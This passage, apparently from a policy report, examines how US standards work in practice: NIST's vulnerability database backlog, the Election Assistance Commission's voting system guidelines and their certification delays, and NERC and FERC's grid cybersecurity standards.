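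For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $729.2 million for research at NIST and a House bill offered $725.4 million, either of which would be a cut of about 14%, according to later slides from NIST (2026). NIST planned to protect its work on AI and cybersecurity, among other priorities. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that in November the Senate, unlike the House, proposed modest increases for science at two other agencies. By early December Congress had still not settled the funding. Agencies were running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation.

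NIST's staff shrank faster than its research budget. CyberScoop (2026) reported early in 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since January 2025, including 89 at the laboratory that validates encryption products. Federal personnel data compiled by the American Institute of Physics (AIP) show that NIST's workforce shrank by roughly a sixth, compared with about 10% for the federal civilian workforce. These losses make it unlikely that extra reviewers shortened the queue for encryption certificates.

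### The vulnerability database

NIST's National Vulnerability Database shows how limited capacity can weaken the controls themselves. When researchers or companies report a software flaw, the report gets a public identification number. NIST's analysts then add a severity score and list the affected products in a format that security software can read, a process called enrichment. Without these details, organisations that want to repair their worst flaws first must identify those flaws themselves. About 300,000 users downloaded data from the database in one month in spring 2026.

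Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General traced the lapse to slow planning and a funding gap. A larger company had bought the existing contractor, and NIST's managers had known since July 2022 that this would make the contractor ineligible for the new contract, which was reserved for small businesses. NIST signed a replacement in May 2024, and the new team was not fully trained until November. CISA had also ended its contribution, which was nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about half the database's funding. The manager in charge did not ask for more money, citing other priorities.

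In May 2024 NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The office calculated that this would require processing 6,200 entries a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The office also checked 226 vulnerabilities that attackers were already using and found that NIST had taken more than one working day to enrich 34% of them. The one-day standard is the office's own and is demanding, but agencies have only two weeks to repair such flaws.

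The missing $3.8 million was less than half of 1% of NIST's research budget, so the agency could have covered it with money from other work, and it eventually did transfer funds. The staff cuts of 2025 can't have caused the lapse either, since they came a year later. A more basic problem is that no law sets a deadline for processing entries, so the database had no deadline protecting its funding when other projects needed money. NIST also had no strategic plan for the database.

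NIST accepted all six of the office's recommendations but objected to the report. Its lawyers argued that the office had ignored laws that oblige NIST to provide vulnerability data, including one that requires severity ratings for open-source software. The office replied that none of those laws names the database or specifies how NIST must run it. The office also estimated that NIST had wasted about $200,000 by repeating work that CISA was doing in its own programme.

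On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry. It now gives priority to the flaws it considers most dangerous, including those in CISA's catalogue, and the rest wait unless someone requests enrichment. It also moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled" without enriching it. NIST (2026) explained that reports had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that it had fallen behind despite enriching nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

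AI is increasing the workload because it helps people find flaws that human researchers would miss. In August 2026 NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to rebuild the database with more automation (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Comments closed on 13 October. The inspector general's office had predicted in May that reports for the year would pass 60,000. By 18 November they had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), which is more than twice the number NIST enriched in its best year.

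## Voting system guidelines under the Help America Vote Act

NIST wrote its own security controls and frameworks, but it only advises on voting machines. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 gave the final decision on voting system guidelines to a new agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), after outdated machines caused problems in the disputed 2000 presidential election.

The idea of national standards was much older than the Act. According to NIST's *VVSG Background*, the National Bureau of Standards concluded in 1975 that national minimum standards for election procedures would be valuable. Congress funded work on the standards in 1984, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which mainly regulates campaign finance, approved a voluntary set in January 1990. State election directors began testing machines against it in 1994. The FEC issued a revised set in 2002, so the EAC had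 a recent text to build on.

### From guideline to polling place

The Act itself sets some broad rules for the states, which the Justice Department can enforce. The detailed technical requirements are in the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), which apply to manufacturers. Federal law lets a state buy machines that don't meet the guidelines, as long as the machines satisfy the Act.

The Act sets one technical figure, the highest error rate a machine may have when counting votes, by adopting the limit in the Federal Election Commission standards in force in October 2002. Only Congress can change that reference, so it is even harder to update than OSHA's forklift rule.

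A new version of the guidelines reaches voters in roughly these steps:

1. A technical committee drafts recommendations with NIST's help. NIST's director chairs it, and the members include election officials, specialists in disability access, representatives of ANSI and an engineering society, and independent experts.
2. The EAC asks for public comment and sends the draft to two advisory boards, one of which has 110 state and local election officials.
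3. At least three of the EAC's four commissioners vote to adopt it. No more than two commissioners may belong to the same party, so one party can't adopt a version alone.
4. Private laboratories win accreditation to test machines against the new version.
5. A manufacturer applies to the EAC, agrees a test plan, pays a laboratory and fixes the faults it finds.
6. The EAC reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate.
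7. The state carries out its own certification, if its law requires one.
8. The state or county buys the machines and trains people to use them.

Some states accept only machines with full federal certification. Others require testing by an accredited laboratory but not federal certification, and some do not use the federal programme at all. The guidelines are therefore binding only in some states, under state laws that the EAC does not control.

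### Two decades of versions

| Version | Adopted | First certificate | Time to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2005 | Early 2009 | Just over 3 years |
| 2007 draft | Never | | |
| 1.1 | March 2015 | None | |
| 2.0 | February 2021 | July 2025 | 4 years 5 months |
| 2.1 | Still a draft in October 2026 | | |

Version 1.0 was released three years and two months after the Act. Drafting took only nine months, from the technical committee's first meeting in July 2004 to its recommendations in April 2005. Much of the remaining time passed before drafting began, because the first commissioners did not take office until December 2003.

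The EAC's certification programme took effect in January 2007, according to its list of *Certified Voting Systems*, and the first system passed about two years later. Congress had already given election officials $3.65 billion in the years right after the Act, and they spent much of it on new machines, probably before the EAC had certified any. Many of the machines recorded votes electronically without a paper copy, and officials replaced a large share of them around 2018 to 2020. If Congress had released the money only after the standard was ready, states might have avoided buying some equipment twice, but they would have kept their punch-card machines for longer.

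The technical committee always saw version 1.0 as a stopgap. In 2007 it sent the EAC a complete rewrite that would have required software independence, meaning that a software fault could not change an election result without leaving evidence. In practice this usually means a paper record that the voter can check. The EAC took comments on the draft but never adopted it, and software independence did not enter the guidelines until version 2.0 in 2021.

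Version 1.1 was a smaller revision. According to Lawrence's *Elections*, an account of how election equipment is tested, the EAC adopted the revision on 31 March 2015 to clarify some requirements and make them easier to test. No manufacturer submitted a system under it. The EAC still accepted applications under version 1.0, so manufacturers had little reason to design to the newer version.

The EAC avoided that mistake with version 2.0. From 15 November 2023, it accepted new systems only under 2.0, apart from limited changes to systems it had already certified, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). Those older systems keep their certificates, and states may still buy them. This was sensible because no 2.0 system was available yet, but it also means the stricter guidelines put no pressure on counties to replace the systems they have.

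Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 received the first 2.0 certificate in July 2025, and a Smartmatic system received the second that November. By October 2026 the EAC's list had four systems. One of the additions, described in *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026), was an update to Hart's first system. It went from application to certificate in less than 11 months, which suggests that later tests will be faster, though an update is easier to test than a new design. The two largest manufacturers, Election Systems & Software (ES&S) and Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion in 2025, were still waiting for 2.0 certification. The EAC's list of *Voting Systems Under Test* showed approved test plans for both in mid-2026.

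States have begun to act on the first certificate. Hart InterCivic announced that Texas was the sixth state to approve Verity Vanguard and named six Virginia localities that planned to use it for the first time in November 2026.

### Why it took so long

The most common explanation for the delays is the EAC's lack of commissioners. Matt Weil of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, noted that the EAC has lacked a quorum for much of its existence, according to NPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission*. The agency lost its quorum at the end of 2010 and did not regain it until early 2015. It adopted version 1.1 within about three months of regaining the quorum, so the text had probably been waiting for a vote.

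The quorum lapsed again in 2018. Axios' *Meet Trump's nominee for the government's election security body* (2018) reported that the EAC could not update the guidelines until it had a third commissioner. Two new commissioners took office in February 2019, and version 2.0 followed two years later. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the earlier lapses delayed both the guidelines and laboratory accreditation.

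But the EAC had a quorum when the 2007 draft arrived, and kept it for about three more years without adopting the text. It also had a quorum throughout the wait for the first 2.0 certificate. That wait had three parts:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From adoption to the first accredited laboratory | 22 months |
| From the first laboratory to the first application | 2 months |
| From the first application to the first certificate | 29 months |

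The government was responsible for the delay before any laboratory could begin testing. At least one manufacturer was ready to apply within two months of the first accreditation, so the first certificate might well have come sooner if accreditation had.

The testing stage was long partly because version 2.0 is so detailed. In *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems*, a study of the transition that the EAC published in May 2026, one laboratory said it may check a system against about 1,200 requirements. Several parts of a system may have to meet the same requirement, so a full campaign can involve 6,000 to 8,000 tests.

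Hart's first system took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory staff time. A team of six could work that many hours in about six months, so most of the 29 months was probably spent on other things. Manufacturers had to correct faults, and the EAC needed time to interpret ambiguous requirements when manufacturers or laboratories asked it to. Those interpretations should help later applicants.

Manufacturers typically pay a laboratory about $1 million to test a new system, several times the estimated cost of certifying an encryption product. A large company can absorb this fee, which would be less than 2% of its revenue from selling 10,000 ballot-marking devices at the $5,598 each that the study projects for 2028. For a small company with a few county contracts, the fee could determine whether it enters the market.

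Few companies make voting machines. In May 2026 only five had systems in testing or had applied, and the bigger ones also had to maintain the machines they had already sold. Officials interviewed for the study said they hesitate to change supplier because of the retraining and the trade-in deals they would lose. One state official tried to bring in another manufacturer, but it seemed interested only in the largest county.

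The EAC has never been large. It had about $1.2 million for fiscal year 2004, when it was supposed to be setting up the whole system. NOTUS's *Trump Purges Election Assistance Commission* reports that the agency doubled in size under President Biden and then shrank to 65 employees after cuts under President Trump. Its leadership also changed often, and in 2024 it was looking for its fourth executive director since 2019, according to Fernando's *US election commission loses another executive director as critical election year begins*. The long wait for a 2.0 certificate coincided with the growth under Biden, so a lack of staff can't fully explain it, though the wait might have been longer without the extra people.

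States add their own delays after the EAC finishes. In Texas, a panel of examiners inspects each system, and the secretary of state holds public hearings before deciding. Some state officials said their process could add months or even a year. Louisiana chose a new system in 2018, but the governor voided the contract because of mistakes in the bidding. A 2021 law added a certification step before bidding, and the state was still testing candidate systems at the time of the EAC's study.

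Some state laws also name an old edition of the guidelines, or the standards that came before them. Where the old text conflicts with version 2.0, such a law could prevent a county from buying a more secure machine. Officials can sometimes interpret the law in a way that avoids the conflict, but in stricter states the legislature would have to change it.

### The EAC's forecast and its price estimate

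Federal certification is only useful once people vote on the certified machines, so the EAC's study projected when that would happen. It combined the nonprofit Verified Voting's record of the equipment each jurisdiction has used since 2006 with machine counts from a 2024 survey of election officials.

The analysts used a method from medical research on survival. For each age, they calculated the share of machines still in service that officials retired at that age. If 100 scanners reach their ninth year and officials retire 20 of them, the retirement rate at that age is 20%. This method let the analysts include the 45% of records that covered equipment still expected to be in use in 2026, which has no known retirement date yet. They left out machine type and the number of registered voters because neither significantly predicted earlier retirement. They then applied the rates to the machines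 in use in 2026.

| Election | Share of 2026 machines replaced by then |
|---|---|
| 2028 presidential | 16% |
| 2030 midterm | 37% |
| 2032 presidential | Just over 54% |

The manufacturers' trade association had predicted nationwide use of 2.0 systems from about 2029. The EAC's forecast is more believable because it is based on how often counties have replaced their machines. But it covers replacement of any kind, and some counties will buy systems certified to version 1.0, so the share of machines that meet version 2.0 in 2032 could be well below half. A large federal grant could speed up replacement, as earlier grants apparently did.

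The study also estimated that replacing every ballot-marking device, scanner and electronic voting machine in 2028 would cost $2.71 billion. It took prices from past contracts, added the increases that manufacturers expected for version 2.0, and adjusted the result for inflation to 2028.

| Machine | Average price, 2021 | Projected price, 2028 | National cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot-marking device | $3,665 | $5,598 | $1.53 billion |
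| Hand-fed scanner | $5,611 | $7,517 | $904 million |
| Batch-fed scanner | $80,157 | $107,388 | $275 million |

The expected price increases of 20% to 50% come from an informal survey of the companies that will sell the machines. The study's comparison with Georgia also gives some reason for doubt. The study estimates that new machines would cost Georgia $182 million, and calls this plausible because the state's 2019 contract was worth $146 million in 2028 dollars. But that contract apparently also covered electronic pollbooks, training and ten years of licence fees. Georgia initially spent $94 million in 2028 dollars on ballot-marking devices and scanners, about half the estimate, and the expected price increases explain only part of the difference.

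The estimate may therefore be too high for the machines, especially since some newer ones might need only an update. Counties would still pay much more in total than the price of the machines, because annual support and software fees can match or exceed the purchase price over a system's life. The study recommends steady federal funding for new machines and for the EAC's certification programme. The EAC has an interest in that conclusion, but counties do have trouble planning when federal money arrives in unpredictable bursts.

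### The change to the wireless rule

The Act reserves no seat on the technical committee for manufacturers, but they had other ways to reach the EAC. Shortly before the vote on version 2.0 in February 2021, the agency's leaders changed a passage that many people had read as banning wireless modems and chips from voting machines. The new wording allowed the hardware if the manufacturer disabled it.

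Computer scientists, voting campaigners and some members of Congress objected that the EAC had met privately with manufacturers and had changed the text after the public process ended. They also thought the new rule was unsafe, because malicious software might switch a disabled chip back on, or a technician might enable it for maintenance and forget to turn it off. An inspector can open a machine to check whether it contains a chip, but it is much harder to prove that no software will ever activate one.

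Benjamin Hovland, then the EAC's chairman, replied that the guidelines still required manufacturers to disable every wireless function and that the agency had relied on NIST's experts. Manufacturers build many systems from ordinary commercial parts, which often include wireless chips. Hovland argued that banning the chips would force manufacturers to use more expensive custom hardware and could reduce competition in an industry that three companies already dominated. He did not want the dispute to delay the other security improvements in version 2.0.

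The point about competition is reasonable because so few companies make these machines. But manufacturers had the same interest in avoiding the expense, and private meetings made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the EAC had tested their argument or simply accepted it. The timing is the more serious problem. Under the Act, the advisory boards and the public comment before the commissioners vote so that they can respond to the text that will be adopted, and a late change to a disputed passage defeats that purpose.

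This is some evidence of capture, but it concerns only one requirement. Version 2.0 as a whole is much stricter than the version manufacturers had been building to, and it raised their costs.

### The March 2025 executive order

On 25 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14248, which directed the EAC to amend version 2.0 of the guidelines. Under the amended text, machines would not count votes from a barcode or QR code, except where voters with disabilities need it, and voters would get a paper record they could check. The order gave the EAC 180 days to review systems under the new rules and rescind all certificates issued under earlier ones.

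Security experts had criticised barcodes for years, because a voter can't read one to check that it matches the printed choices. But the 180-day timetable was unrealistic. When it ended on 21 September 2025, only one system had passed even the existing version 2.0, which had been adopted more than four years earlier. If the EAC had rescinded every earlier certificate by then, the country would probably have had no federally certified machines left.

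The barcode rule could also have affected many voters. By the EAC's count, 838 jurisdictions with 72 million registered voters use ballot-marking devices or electronic machines for everyone who votes in person on election day. Many of those devices print votes as barcodes.

The best-known court rulings on Trump's order concern its instruction that the EAC require documentary proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form, not the voting system guidelines. A federal judge blocked that instruction on the grounds that the Constitution gives Congress and the states the main authority over elections, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (2026). The injunctions of October 2025 and January 2026 that Ballotpedia's *Election Assistance Commission* describes also concern citizenship rules. The guidelines came up in Washington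 State's lawsuit, where the Brennan Center, which advocates wider access to voting, told the court that they were critical to running elections (Brennan Center's *Amicus Brief in State of Washington v. Trump*).

### The dispute over decertification

The order alarmed election officials, and the EAC's commissioners assured them at several meetings that the agency would not decertify any system. In *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines?*, Free Speech For People, an advocacy group that had also opposed the wireless change, then accused the agency of reversing course. The EAC had started looking at systems that run outdated software, and Commissioner Christy McCormick said the work began "in accordance with the president's order". The group agreed that outdated software was a problem, but asked why an agency that had neglected it for decades was acting now.

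The policy the EAC published in January 2026, *NOC 26-01* (2026), was much narrower than the order. It removes a system from the certified list only when no jurisdiction uses it and its manufacturer no longer supports it. No voter would notice such a removal, so the commissioners seem to have kept their promise on this point.

Meanwhile, the White House explored using emergency powers to change voting systems without the EAC, according to *Trump looked to bypass federal election agency, report says* (Sobhan, 2026). A May 2026 wire story in the Miami Herald described efforts by Kurt Olsen, a White House adviser, to find evidence that foreigners had hacked Dominion machines, which at least 27 states used in 2024. Repeated investigations and lawsuits since 2020 have found no such evidence.

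On 9 July 2026 Trump removed the three remaining commissioners; the fourth had already left. He dismissed the two Democrats, Hovland and Thomas Hicks, by email and allowed McCormick, a Republican, to resign (Huseman, 2026, *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*). A White House official said the president had the right to remove people who might not be "totally aligned" with the task of securing elections, and cited a Supreme Court decision on his power over independent agencies. The official gave no more specific reason. The EAC had resisted Trump's demand for proof of citizenship (Barrow, 2026, *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting*).

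The agency stayed open. Testing and certification may continue because the commissioners had delegated routine work to the staff, according to the EAC's *Commission Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026). Stella (2026) found in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that the agency was still doing much of its core work three months later.

Delegation to staff protects the testing programme from delays, but it leaves manufacturers less protected against a political decision. The Institute for Responsive Government (2026) notes that staff can also decertify a system, while only commissioners can hear a formal appeal. A manufacturer that lost its certificate could not appeal within the agency until the Senate confirmed new commissioners, although it could still go to court.

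After his dismissal, Hovland co-wrote *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (2026) for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. It argues that decertification must follow the fact-based process in the EAC's programme manual. Hovland has an obvious stake in the dispute, but he knows the process well. But the manual is only a partial safeguard, because it relies on staff who no longer have commissioners between them and the White House.

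A wrongful decertification would do the most harm in states whose laws require a federal certificate. Those states chose to rely on the EAC when it was a bipartisan agency whose policy decisions needed three votes. Depending on the state's law, officials might have to stop buying or even using a machine because of a federal decision under guidelines that are supposed to be voluntary.

The removals also left nobody at the EAC with the power to adopt the barcode ban that Trump's own order asked for, because only commissioners can amend the guidelines. The EAC's advisory committees were reviewing draft version 2.1 in May 2026, and it was still awaiting approval in October, according to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Staff can keep collecting comments and revising the draft, but the EAC can't adopt it until it has at least three commissioners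 again. After the quorum lapsed in 2010, restoring it took about four years.

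## Cybersecurity standards for the power grid

Cybersecurity standards for the American power grid bind every company they cover, whereas the voting guidelines bind only where a state applies them. A company that breaks a grid standard can be fined. Congress made these standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after a blackout in the Northeast that cost an estimated $10 billion, but it left the drafting to a private body.

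### A regulator that cannot write the rules

The Act required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, to choose one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. In July 2006 FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which had been issuing voluntary standards. The standards cover the bulk power system, meaning large power plants and high-voltage lines, but not the local networks that deliver electricity to homes.

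A standard becomes binding in these steps:

1. A NERC team drafts the text and takes comments.
2. Industry representatives vote on it, and NERC's board adopts it.
3. FERC approves the standard if it finds it reasonable and in the public interest. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back.
4. Regional bodies audit companies under agreements with NERC. NERC or FERC can impose fines.

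The U.S. Code requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter, but it can't write or edit one itself, whereas the communications regulator can step in with its own rules under the wiretap law. FERC used this power as recently as July 2026, when it ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

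The statute requires openness, due process and a balance of interests, but it doesn't mention a ballot. It also requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid. Unlike NIST and the Election Assistance Commission, NERC doesn't depend on Congress for an annual budget, because it spreads its costs among electricity users.

### The first standards and their exceptions

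NERC began work on cybersecurity before the Act. According to ERCOT (2008), the Texas grid operator, the formal request came in May 2003 and drafting began in June 2004. The industry approved eight standards in March 2006, NERC filed them with FERC that August, and FERC approved them in January 2008. The standards covered subjects such as staff training, network boundaries, physical security and recovery plans.

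The text the industry approved gave companies several ways to avoid its requirements. Companies were to use "reasonable business judgment" in applying all eight standards. According to an accompanying NERC document, this meant that a regulator or court should not substitute its own judgment for a company's except in extreme circumstances. Some requirements let a company record its "acceptance of risk" instead of complying. Others applied only where "technically feasible", and according to the same document, no company had to replace equipment to comply.

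FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) approved the standards but directed NERC to remove the first two phrases. FERC reasoned that on a connected grid, a risk one company accepts can affect its neighbours. It kept the exception for technical feasibility but required companies to justify each use and get approval.

FERC could have returned the standards to NERC instead of approving them, but the grid would then have had no mandatory cybersecurity rules while NERC rewrote them. In its comments, NIST recommended approving the standards as a stopgap and moving within two or three years to standards based on its own security controls. FERC acknowledged that NIST's controls might protect the grid better, but only told NERC to consider them.

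### Why so few companies found anything critical

The first of the eight standards required each company to list its critical assets, such as important power plants and substations, and the computers needed to run them. A company that found none was exempt from the other seven. Each company devised its own method for making the list.

Engineers designed the grid to survive the loss of any one component, which gave companies an argument for leaving equipment off their lists of critical assets. Suppose a region has ten power plants of 500 megawatts each and needs 4,300 megawatts. It can lose any one plant and still have 4,500, so by this reasoning none of the ten is critical. But an attacker who used the same software flaw to shut down two plants would leave the region with only 4,000.

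One company told FERC that any generator in New England could logically reach this conclusion. FERC answered that this reasoning would leave every plant and substation in the country unprotected. An attacker can also misuse equipment, not just switch it off. In an experiment called Aurora, the Idaho National Laboratory showed that a cyberattack could make a generator destroy itself.

FERC's answer had little effect at first. *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reported that only 29% of generation owners and operators, and just under 63% of transmission owners, had identified even one critical asset. Assante expected low numbers from small companies, but he suspected that others had missed assets that qualified. He suggested they treat everything as critical until they could show otherwise.

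A FERC (2009) letter called the survey results "of significant concern" and noted how much discretion the standards allowed. Companies had a reason to keep their asset lists short, since each listing brought more requirements and possible fines. The survey can't show how many companies deliberately kept theirs short, but FERC officials later said reporting had not improved much.

### The long wait for version 5

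| Version | FERC approval | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2008 | First mandatory standards |
| 2 | September 2009 | Some of the changes FERC ordered in 2008 |
| 3 | March 2010 | Further changes |
| 4 | April 2012 | 17 fixed criteria for critical assets |
| 5 | November 2013 | Every system rated low, medium or high impact |

NERC removed "reasonable business judgment" in version 2 but took much longer to make the harder changes. The DOE Office of Inspector General's 2011 audit, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Monitoring of Power Grid Cyber Security*, reports one FERC official's estimate that NERC had not addressed as many as 95% of the changes ordered in 2008. The audit also lists several important omissions, including a check on whether companies' lists of critical assets were complete.

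The auditors partly blamed FERC for not using its power to set deadlines for the changes. FERC replied that the law requires industry deliberation, which made it impossible to develop good standards as fast as the auditors wanted. A senior FERC official had also told Congress that the regulator had to either reject an inadequate standard or approve it and order changes, which restarted a process that could take years.

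In April 2012, FERC finally gave NERC a deadline of 31 March 2013 to submit standards that fully complied with the 2008 order. NERC filed version 5 two months early. It had already planned to file by autumn 2012, so the deadline probably did more to limit further delay than to speed up the work.

Version 4 never took effect, because FERC let companies go straight from version 3 to version 5, which took effect in 2016. For about eight years after FERC identified the problem, companies therefore kept using their own methods to decide what was critical.

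Version 5 largely closed that gap by rating every relevant system as at least low-impact, an approach NERC based on its review of NIST's work. But it set no specific controls for low-impact systems and provided no objective way to judge the controls companies chose. In 17 places it also required companies to "identify, assess, and correct" their own deficiencies.

NERC wanted to stop treating every small lapse as a violation. FERC supported that aim, but its *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) found the wording too vague. FERC had earlier warned that a company could put off looking for problems until just before an audit. It approved version 5 anyway, gave NERC a year to remove or fix the phrase, and ordered it to deal with the low-impact systems.

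### Whether the ballot weakened the text

In 2006 and again in the vote on version 5, the industry approved wording that let companies decide much of what compliance meant, and FERC ordered changes. This is good evidence that the industry will accept weaker standards than the regulator wants. It doesn't show that the vote itself weakened the standards, since the drafters may have started with weak text. Settling that would require comparing the drafts before and after each ballot.

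The industry was also divided. NERC and some of the companies that commented agreed to drop "reasonable business judgment" and "acceptance of risk". NIST's security controls, which no industry body votes on, also let agencies set their own repair times. Vague wording therefore isn't limited to standards that companies vote on, though it is more suspicious when the voters must comply with the standard.

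The auditors also found weaknesses in the technical requirements. The first standards required only six characters in a password, while FERC required 12 on its own systems. The standards also set no limit on failed login attempts. The auditors objected that companies had to change passwords only once a year, but NIST later advised against routine changes.

Power companies reasonably replied that they understood their equipment better than a regulator could. Much of the equipment in substations and power plants dates from a time when designers gave little thought to security, and it can't easily take software updates. Publicly owned utilities also warned that inadequately tested patches could be dangerous. FERC accepted this point and widened the technical exception to cover steps that would be unsafe or operationally unreasonable.

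Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's *Beyond regulatory capture* argues more broadly against treating the industry's role mainly as a threat. It says that the knowledge needed to regulate complex industries often exists only inside them, and that the usual focus on capture has limited understanding of how expertise works in regulation. This is a good reason not to assume that FERC could simply have written better rules, but FERC did not need the industry's knowledge to see that a company should not be able to excuse itself from a mandatory standard.

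Companies also argued that rules they had helped write would be practical enough to follow. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, told FERC that the first standards balanced ambition against what companies could sustain. That may be true, but under those standards a company that listed no critical assets could comply with almost no change to its security.

Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that the case for letting the industry regulate itself has weakened. They say it depended on utilities' expertise, clear measures of accountability and a close match between public and private interests, and that these conditions no longer hold now that power companies compete and the climate is changing. Their argument is about reliability in general and applies only partly to cybersecurity, because companies' knowledge of their own control systems still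 matters there.

### Two later orders

FERC's later orders better show how fast the arrangement works once established. In July 2016, FERC told NERC to write a standard on supply-chain security, which covers risks from the software and equipment that companies buy. In January 2023, it ordered a standard on monitoring inside networks, so that companies could detect intruders who had got past the outer defences.

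| Stage | First standards | Supply chain | Internal monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting begins or FERC orders it | June 2004 | July 2016 | January 2023 |
| NERC files the standard | August 2006 | September 2017 | June 2024 |
| FERC approves it | January 2008 | October 2018 | June 2025 |
| First compliance date | June 2008 | October 2020 | October 2028 |
| Total | 4 years | 4 years 3 months | 5 years 9 months |

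The 2028 date comes from NERC's plan for the original monitoring standard and applies to control centres. Some other sites have until 2030.

FERC approved both later standards within two and a half years of ordering them, faster than the average rule in GAO's 2009 study. Drafting and voting took 14 months for the supply chain standard and 17 for the monitoring standard, and FERC's reviews took about a year each. The longest stage was the time FERC and NERC then gave companies to comply, so the ballot was not the main source of delay.

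Some companies had to comply with the first standards within five months of approval, but only with 13 of the 41 requirements, which focused on paperwork such as recovery plans. Access controls, software patches and protection against malware came later, and power plant owners had until December 2009 to comply. The auditors thought this was the wrong order, but FERC defended it as a way to get as much security in place as soon as possible.

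No commenter opposed approval of the monitoring standard, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. FERC nonetheless found the standard's scope too narrow and, in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), ordered NERC to extend monitoring beyond the protected network perimeter. FERC approved the wider version on 10 August 2026, again without opposition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. NERC can evidently revise a standard within about 14 months when the request is narrow and nobody objects.

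The president has also acted on supply chains without waiting for NERC. An executive order of 26 August 2026 declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*. The order covers both hardware and software and applies at 69 kilovolts and above, while the bulk system generally starts at 100 kilovolts.

### What is known about the effect on security

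There is little evidence on whether the standards have made the grid safer. Zonouz and Li (2025), who studied how power companies deal with the standards, noted that researchers had done little work on how organisations engage with cybersecurity regulation. Texas A&M's *Interviews reveal insights into 15 years of NERC CIP cybersecurity standards* (2025) describes a study of industry experts that found both successful practices and areas where the rules could adapt to new threats. Such interviews can show which requirements people find useful, but not how many attacks the standards prevented.

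Compliance records don't settle the question either. One regional auditor told the DOE Office of Inspector General that a company could meet the standard with a recovery plan containing wrong instructions, because the standard required only that a plan exist. Auditors raised wider concerns with the companies they visited but left them out of their formal reports, so NERC and FERC mostly heard about problems like missing signatures and late training.

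FERC joined 10 of the 54 cybersecurity audits and spot checks that regional bodies carried out in 2009. It now publishes lessons from audits, which are more informative than violation counts. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, FERC staff found new power plants running before their owners had registered them, and shared control centres that companies had rated low impact. Staff also raised questions about the access companies give to AI tools. The control-centre finding resembles the 2009 problem because a low rating still brings lighter requirements.

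The standards almost certainly led some companies to adopt basic protections they would otherwise have put off. No one knows how much these protections reduced the risk of a blackout. A serious attack on the grid would be rare even without the standards, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that they work.

### The smart grid standards that FERC declined to adopt

Congress tried a different arrangement for the smart grid in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. A smart grid uses digital meters, sensors and controls to manage electricity, and these devices need common standards to exchange data. Congress directed NIST to coordinate the standards and FERC to adopt them once FERC found "sufficient consensus".

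NIST published its first framework in January 2010, and in October it told FERC that five groups of international standards were ready for consideration. But Smart Grid Security (2011), an industry blog, noted that at the September 2010 deadline, NIST's security guidance did not yet cover some planned topics, including defences against combined cyber and physical attacks.

In July 2011 FERC declined to adopt any of the five groups of standards because it found too little consensus. Commenters had worried about security gaps and the effects of adopting individual standards too early. FERC instead encouraged companies to keep working through NIST's process.

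The standards continued as voluntary documents. NIST issued new editions of its framework in 2012, 2014 and 2021, and the panel NIST had set up to coordinate the work became a private organisation funded by its members. Utilities adopted some of the standards, including one for communication between devices in substations. Companies had a reason to use those standards without an order, since equipment that can't exchange data causes problems for its owner.

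Security gave them less reason, because much of the damage from an attack falls on customers and neighbouring companies. A 2012 audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General cited GAO's finding of weaknesses in how the smart grid security guidelines were implemented and enforced. DOE was already funding smart grid projects by then, so federal money arrived before the standards were settled, as it had with voting machines.

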